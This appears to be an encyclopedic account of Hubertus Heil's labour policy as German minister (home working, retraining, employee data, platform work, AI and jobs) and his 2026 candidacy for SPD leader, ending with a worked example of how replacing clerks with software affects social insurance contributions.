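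A second draft, which also failed to become law, only required employers to discuss a request to work from home and give reasons for refusing it. From January 2021, a temporary pandemic order from Heil's ministry required companies to offer home working unless compelling operational reasons prevented it. The order went further than the 24 days, but it was meant to reduce infections and ended in 2022 with most of the other restrictions.

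The works council law made two lasting changes. It gave works councils a say in how a firm organises mobile work, though not in whether it offers any, and it extended statutory accident insurance to cover people working at home to the same extent as at the workplace. In 2021 the three-party coalition renewed the promise of a right to discuss home working, but it broke up without passing it.

### Retraining

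Retraining matters more than unemployment benefit if AI changes jobs faster than it removes them, and Heil legislated on it three times. The Qualification Opportunities Act of 2019 opened the Federal Employment Agency's training subsidies to employees whose work might be replaced by technology, whatever their age or qualifications. Until then the money had gone mainly to unskilled workers, older workers and staff of small firms. The agency could pay the whole cost of a course and up to 75 percent of wages during it at companies with fewer than ten employees, but usually no more than a quarter of either at companies with 250 or more. In 2020 the Work of Tomorrow Act raised the subsidies for firms where a large part of the workforce needed new skills and lowered the required course length from more than 160 hours to more than 120.

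The third law, passed in 2023, introduced a training allowance from April 2024. It replaces part of the pay workers lose during training, at the normal rates for short-time work. The employer pays for the course and needs an agreement with the works council or the union. The allowance is for companies where structural change affects at least a fifth of the workforce, or a tenth in smaller firms, so it does little for an individual who wants to leave a declining occupation.

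Social Europe's *Into a new era of work* counts the first two laws as improvements but notes that most people have no time for a course after a 40-hour week and caring for a family, a problem that subsidies do not solve. Heil wanted to address this by letting employees agree with their employer on up to a year of paid education leave, as in Austria. The FDP objected to the cost, and the cabinet omitted the leave from its bill in March 2023. The FDP's concern had some basis, since Austria abolished its own scheme in 2025 to save money.

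### The employee data bill

Software that assigns shifts or measures performance needs data about the people it manages. German law covered such data mainly in one general clause of the data protection act, leaving courts to work out the details. In summer 2020 the Policy Lab set up an independent advisory council, which delivered its recommendations in January 2022. The labour and interior ministries then agreed on proposals in twelve areas and discussed them with employers, unions and regulators in spring 2023. In March 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled on an almost identical clause in Hesse state law, which cast doubt on the federal clause and made the matter more urgent.

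Dujić told the digital committee in November 2023 that the bill would ideally be ready by the end of the year. A draft did not circulate until October 2024. It would have limited covert surveillance and profiling and required employers to tell employees when they used AI to assess them. About four weeks later the coalition collapsed, and the draft never reached the cabinet. SPD ministers led both ministries, so the quarrels with the FDP are unlikely to explain the whole delay.

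### Platform work

The riders' demonstration of 2018 slowly led to proposals. The Lab first held separate hearings with eight platform workers and eight platform operators. It then invited workers, operators, unions, insurers and researchers to two parallel four-day workshops, which used different methods but produced similar results. In November 2020 Heil presented the ministry's key points. Under these proposals, platforms would help pay for their self-employed workers' pensions, workers would be able to take their customer ratings to a competitor, and platforms would carry more of the burden of proof in disputes over employment status.

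Days later the Federal Labour Court ruled that a man was an employee of a platform for which he had done 2,978 small jobs in eleven months, such as checking product displays in shops and petrol stations. Existing law could therefore cover platform workers, but he had to go through three courts to get the ruling, and it did not automatically apply to anyone else.

Heil did not turn the key points into a German law, partly because the European Commission proposed a directive in December 2021. Its central rule is a presumption of employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the worker counts as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Workers managed by software also gain the right to receive information about automated systems, to have a human review important decisions and to contest those decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations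 to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

Heil's officials had worked on the subject since 2018, and his ministry led on the German position, but the FDP feared that the presumption would catch people who were genuinely self-employed and wanted to stay that way. When coalition partners disagree on an EU law, Germany usually abstains. An abstention makes the law harder to pass, because most EU laws need the support of 55 percent of member states with 65 percent of the population, and an abstention adds nothing to either figure. In February 2024 a compromise on the directive failed because Germany, France, Estonia and Greece withheld their support. Estonia and Greece then switched to supporting it. On 14 October 2024 the member states adopted the directive with no votes against and, as Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) notes, only Germany abstaining.

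Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and Germany missed the deadline. A week before the deadline, the labour ministry told rbb that it had no draft bill yet but would present one soon (*Deutschland verfehlt EU-Frist für besseren Schutz von Lieferfahrern*), although in August 2025 the government had told the AfD that the Policy Lab worked on such a draft during the previous parliament. In mid-October, according to Thoughts of a European, the directive was not yet fully in force in any member state.

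The Bundesrat had called for a draft before the deadline. It also suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their riders directly, which *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports. This proposal goes beyond the directive because some platforms now hand deliveries to subcontractors. A subcontractor's rider may already be formally an employee, so a presumption of employment does not help much if the subcontractor underpays or disappears. Heil had already dealt with the same problem by making parcel firms liable for their subcontractors and by banning subcontracting in slaughterhouses.

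### What Heil said about AI

As minister, Heil usually talked about AI as something that politics could shape. In a line typical of his later speeches, he said for the 2019 re:publica conference that "our focus is on human beings and the benefits to society" (re:publica's *Policy Lab Digital, Work & Society*). He was more specific about nursing, telling the health magazine *Apotheken Umschau* that AI could take over paperwork and so make the job more human again, but could not replace people in care, as the medical news site Journalmed reported. He also expected AI to prevent accidents at work. The left-wing weekly Jungle World quotes him on this and argues that politicians ignore how AI lifts some workers into good jobs and pushes others into poverty.

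Heil did not expect AI to cause mass unemployment. Dujić told the digital committee that Heil had repeatedly said in public that AI would not destroy jobs on balance. The ministry expected many occupations to change and thought the total number of jobs might even grow. Its main remedy was therefore training, together with a say for employees in how their firms introduced AI. Heil wrote the foreword to *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a joint study of AI at work by an employer and a union.

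His best-known forecast is that by 2035 there will be no job unrelated to AI. EUfactcheck's *By 2035, there will be no job that is unrelated to AI* traces it to an April 2023 interview with the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel*. When EUfactcheck asked for the data behind the date, the ministry supplied none, and a ministry newsletter had softened the claim to "virtually no job". EUfactcheck still rated the forecast "mostly true", which seems generous. Much of its evidence concerns tasks that AI could take over rather than the presence of AI in every workplace, and in a survey it cites, only 38 percent of employees used AI tools.

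But the forecast is easy to fulfil, because a roofer whose employer plans the week with AI software has a job "related to AI" even if the roofing itself does not change. Bas has since brought the date forward to 2030. In May 2026 she told the re:publica conference that every job would have some connection to AI by then, according to dpa's *KI führt eher zum Jobumbau als zum Jobabbau* (2026). She added that AI was changing jobs more than cutting them, and that young people starting work in Germany had not yet suffered the disadvantages that early studies had found in the United States.

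Heil's claim about the number of jobs matters more, and German research from 2025 is compatible with it. Zika, Hassemer and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, compared a future with much wider use of AI to one without it. Over fifteen years, they expected total employment to be about the same in both, but about 1.6 million jobs to disappear or be created because of AI. This is a model calculation that depends on assumptions made in 2025 about how capable AI would become and how fast firms would adopt it. Even if it proves right, a stable total does little for people who lose their own jobs, so Heil's retraining laws are a fairer test of his optimism than the forecast.

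Heil does not appear to have spoken as minister about humans losing control of advanced AI. The digital and economics ministries handled that subject and represented Germany at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023.

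## Out of government and standing for the party leadership, 2025–2026

### Losing the ministry

In the federal election of February 2025 the SPD won 16.4 percent of the vote, its worst result in any Bundestag election. Party co-leader Lars Klingbeil called that night for a generational change in the party. The SPD still returned to government as junior partner of the CDU and CSU under Friedrich Merz, with seven ministries. When the party presented its ministers on 5 May, Heil was not among them. Klingbeil became finance minister and vice-chancellor, and Bärbel Bas, a former president of the Bundestag, became labour minister.

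The party leadership publicly presented the new team as a renewal. Age explains little in Heil's case, because Bas is four years older than he is and Boris Pistorius, who stayed on as defence minister, is twelve years older. The press more convincingly pointed to the party's need to balance men and women and the different regions. The SPD named four women and three men, and two of the men, Klingbeil and Pistorius, come from Lower Saxony, as Heil does. Keeping him would probably have meant dropping one of them or the third man, who comes from eastern Germany.

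Heil also wanted to chair the parliamentary group. He said publicly that he would not stand because the job required the full support of the party leadership, which he did not have. The post went to Matthias Miersch, who is also a man from Lower Saxony, so neither region nor gender can explain why Heil missed out again. Klingbeil probably did not want Heil in the post. Münch and Wegener date the rivalry between the two men to 2025 at the latest. The Bürgergeld may also have counted against Heil, since the new coalition had agreed to replace it, which would be easier for a minister who had not written the law.

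### An ordinary member of parliament

Heil kept his Bundestag seat and joined the foreign affairs committee as an ordinary member. The committee is prestigious and prepares the Bundestag's decisions on sending troops abroad, but it handles few bills and has no say on pensions or labour law, the subjects Heil knew best. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *SPD-Vorsitz*, the only other post left for him was church commissioner of the SPD parliamentary group, responsible for its relations with religious communities.

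Heil lost his party office soon afterwards. He had been one of the SPD's deputy leaders since December 2019, and his term ended at the party congress in Berlin in June 2025, which elected Petra Köpping, Serpil Midyatli, Achim Post, Anke Rehlinger and Alexander Schweitzer as deputies. At the same congress, Bas became co-leader with 95 percent of the vote, while Klingbeil received just under 65 percent. Both ran unopposed. Many delegates blamed Klingbeil for the election defeat and resented that he had come out of it with more power.

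### Bas resigns

On 12 October 2026 Bas resigned as party leader and labour minister, citing a death in her family and public attacks on her. Schweitzer took over the ministry. Klingbeil announced the same day that a party congress would elect the whole leadership around the turn of the year, and left open whether he would stand again (ntv's *Klingbeil* (2026)). He said he would remain vice-chancellor and finance minister (Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Klingbeil*).

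Heil reacted within a week. When asked on the public broadcaster ARD on Sunday, 18 October, whether he would stand, he said he could not rule it out. Güler (2026), in *Hubertus Heil und der SPD-Vorsitz*, calls the answer half joking and half evasive, and doubts that it surprised anyone in the party. Heil also said his decision would depend partly on the policies the SPD adopted in the following weeks (ntv, *Ex-Minister Hubertus Heil erwägt Kandidatur für SPD-Vorsitz*, 2026). This let him test his support without committing himself, and gave him a reason to withdraw if he found too little.

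A few days later, Philipp Türmer, the head of the party's youth wing, indirectly helped Heil. In ntv's *Juso-Chef will Klingbeil als SPD-Vorsitzenden absägen* (2026), Türmer advises Klingbeil not to seek re-election as party leader if he wants to stay in the government.

### The letter of 14 November

Heil declared his candidacy on Saturday, 14 November, in a three-page letter to the party executive and the SPD's state associations. He wrote that he would stand as "one of the chairs" at the congress in Bremen in January 2027 and would devote himself to the job with all his strength. He did not name a running mate.

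The letter went against the executive's request, relayed a few days earlier, to discuss names only internally until it made a joint proposal, by 16 December at the latest. Heil had good reason to ignore this, because Klingbeil led the executive and a candidate who waited for its proposal would have had to oppose an agreement that had already been reached.

The passages quoted in the press contain little policy. Heil says that the SPD will grow stronger only if it is more visible and has "clear concepts and new ideas", and that people must know what it stands for. Schulze quotes several such sentences in a row, which makes them look worse. The promise of "full attention" was more pointed. Heil did not need to name Klingbeil, but it was plainly aimed at him, since he was running both the party and the finance ministry.

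### Two leaders, and whether they should be ministers

The SPD's rules have allowed two people to lead the party jointly since 2019, and a woman and a man have done so ever since. Delegates vote on each of them separately. If the party keeps this arrangement, there is at most one place for a man, and Heil and Klingbeil are competing for it. But the party could choose a woman as sole leader, which would exclude both men. The Jusos say in a motion quoted by Walsroder Zeitung that a woman "needs no man at her side" to lead the SPD.

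Klingbeil's critics object to his being both finance minister and party leader because a finance minister has too little time for the party and has to defend compromises with the CDU and CSU that blur what the SPD itself wants. Several of the party's working groups, including those for women and for members over 60, have therefore proposed separating the party leadership from government office "at federal level". Because the rule would cover only federal office, Manuela Schwesig, the favourite for the woman's place, could remain premier of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern.

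The case for separating the party leadership from cabinet office is weaker than it sounds. A party leader outside the cabinet still sits on the coalition committee, where the governing parties settle their disputes, and has to defend the results. Münch and Wegener make this point about Schwesig, who has often criticised the government from her state and would have to agree to its compromises as leader. The SPD's experience with such leaders is mixed. Andrea Nahles led the party from outside the cabinet from 2018 and resigned after little more than a year. Her successors, Saskia Esken and Norbert Walter-Borjans, held no ministries either, and the SPD won the 2021 election under them. A leader without a ministry has more time, but whether voters see a clearer party depends on how far that leader is willing to quarrel with the SPD's ministers.

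Heil is also an awkward advocate for separating the party leadership from ministerial office. He was both deputy party leader and a minister for more than five years, though a deputy has far less to do than a leader. He can now offer the party his full attention because the SPD under Klingbeil left him out of the cabinet.

### The case for Heil and the case against

Hinck (2026), in *Kandidatur zum SPD-Vorsitz*, a comment in *taz*, welcomes Heil's candidacy because it forces Klingbeil and others to declare themselves instead of settling the matter behind closed doors. Hinck also thinks it gives a voice to members who feel that Klingbeil treats the party as an appendage of its ministers. Hinck argues that long years in government have turned the SPD into a machine of officials who treat politics as a list to work through. Hinck considers Heil a good speaker and closer to the party's mood than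 Klingbeil, though not a hero of the grassroots.

Heil's opponents reply that he had many chances to shape the SPD and does not stand for a change of course. This criticism is hard to dismiss, because he was general secretary twice, then deputy leader, and for seven years ran the ministry that matters most to the party's voters. Hinck's complaint about working through a list also fits a minister who carried out coalition agreements law by law. Heil can fairly defend his record by saying that he did not make the final decisions in any of these posts and that coalition partners stopped or cut down several of his plans, but delegates would still not know what he would change as leader.

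It is also still unclear who would do better with voters. Münch and Wegener note that the backlash against the Bürgergeld also damaged Heil. Klingbeil heads the finance ministry and has the support of Pistorius and Schweitzer, neither of whom wants the leadership. He says he can help the party in a difficult phase but is not clinging to the post.

### A contested vote

Heil has said he will stand even against the wishes of the party leadership, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Heil bereit zu Kampfkandidatur um SPD-Vorsitz*. SPD congresses usually confirm a leader who has no serious opponent. The best-known exception was in Mannheim in 1995, when Oskar Lafontaine won over the delegates with a speech and then defeated the sitting leader, Rudolf Scharping. Heil can also win over an audience with a speech, and he may need to do so in Bremen because nobody knows how the delegates are divided.

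Heil's appearance at the Jusos' congress in Bochum at the end of November was a small test. Klingbeil had cancelled, and Heil said more than once that an SPD leader belongs at the congress. Walsroder Zeitung's *Lars Klingbeil sagt ab, Hubertus Heil krempelt die Ärmel hoch* also describes a hall so restless at times that the organisers asked for more concentration. Türmer told delegates that some people in the leadership seemed to see themselves as insolvency administrators, and called for an end to the "waffle" about the political centre. The Jusos voted to separate the party leadership from federal office. That helps Heil against Klingbeil, but delegates who want the party to move left have no obvious reason to prefer him to someone new.

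The next evening Heil made his case on the ARD talk show *Caren Miosga*. Express' *Habe da wirklich Lust drauf* compares the appearance to a public job application.

At the end of November Heil was the only prominent candidate to have declared. Klingbeil and Schwesig were both keeping their options open. Klingbeil, who had received 65 percent when he ran unopposed, first wanted to know whether he could expect a respectable result. Anke Rehlinger, premier of Saarland, did not want the job because her state votes in April 2027. Party members also mentioned the construction minister, Verena Hubertz, who is close to Klingbeil. MOZ's *SPD* expects that surprise candidates may come forward if Schwesig declines.

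### AI and the funding of social insurance

During the campaign, Heil returned to the subject of AI in an interview that the newspaper group RedaktionsNetzwerk Deutschland (RND) published on 18 November. Asked whether companies should pay social contributions on work done by AI, he replied that AI would transform the world of work and that, if it drove economic strength, it would also help to fund the state and social insurance. He added that AI needed clear rules so that it served people, rather than people serving algorithms or merely the profits of global technology companies. The news agency dts's summary of the interview, published by Unternehmen-Heute as *Heil sieht KI als Möglichkeit zur Finanzierung der Sozialsysteme*, does not include a mechanism for raising the money.

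Heil's answer may be a forecast that AI will make the economy grow and so bring in more from existing taxes and contributions, or a demand that companies pay something new. As minister, he expected that AI would not reduce the number of jobs on balance. If he still believes this, there is little need for a new levy. A candidate seeking votes from both wings of the party also has an interest in leaving the question open.

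The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger of the CDU, has been more specific than Heil. He wants a tax on revenue generated with AI. Gerke's *Digitalminister will KI-Steuer* links the proposal to changes in the labour market. Wildberger predicts strong growth from AI but also a harder start for young people looking for work, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* (2026). His government had been less worried in August, when it saw no systematic job cuts from AI and relied on further training, according to heise online (2026).

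German social insurance depends on wages, so it loses money when software replaces paid hours. Contributions for pensions, health, long-term care and unemployment insurance come to about 42 percent of gross pay, split roughly equally between employer and employee. Suppose an insurance company employs ten clerks at 3,500 euros a month each. Their contributions amount to 14,700 euros a month. The company then buys software for 4,000 euros a month, which does the work of four clerks, and lets those jobs go:

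| Per month, in euros | Ten clerks | Six clerks and software |
|---|---|---|
| Gross wages | 35,000 | 21,000 |
| Social contributions | 14,700 | 8,820 |
| Cost to the company, including its half of contributions | 42,350 | 29,410 |

The insurance funds lose 5,880 euros a month although the company does as much work as before. The company saves 12,940 euros. If all of this becomes profit, taxes of about 30 percent bring in about 3,900 euros, but that goes to federal, state and local budgets instead of the insurance funds. The loss disappears if the four clerks find new jobs at the same pay. Nationally, the effect therefore depends on total wages. If they fell by 5 percent, the contribution rate would have to rise from 42 to about 44 percent to bring in the same amount. The economics minister, Katherina Reiche, warned in October that the rate could reach 47.1 percent without reforms (ntv's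 *Sozialbeiträge drohen laut Reiche auf 47,1 Prozent zu steigen* (2026)).

The main objection to taxing AI is that it makes companies pay for becoming more productive, and so slows the growth that is supposed to fund the welfare state. A tax on revenue also falls on companies that make no profit. It is hard to say how much of a carmaker's revenue is "generated with AI" if AI writes some of its software and plans its shifts. Such a tax would apply equally to a program that takes over a nurse's paperwork and one that replaces a clerk.

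Supporters can answer that the present system is not neutral either. In the example, contributions raise the cost of the four clerks from 14,000 to 16,940 euros, but none are due on the software, so a company may replace people even where the software is hardly better. An older proposal would not require a definition of AI. In the 1980s Austria's social affairs minister, Alfred Dallinger, proposed basing employers' contributions on all the value a company adds, including its profits, instead of on wages alone. Opponents called it a machine tax and objected that it would discourage investment, and Austria never introduced it.
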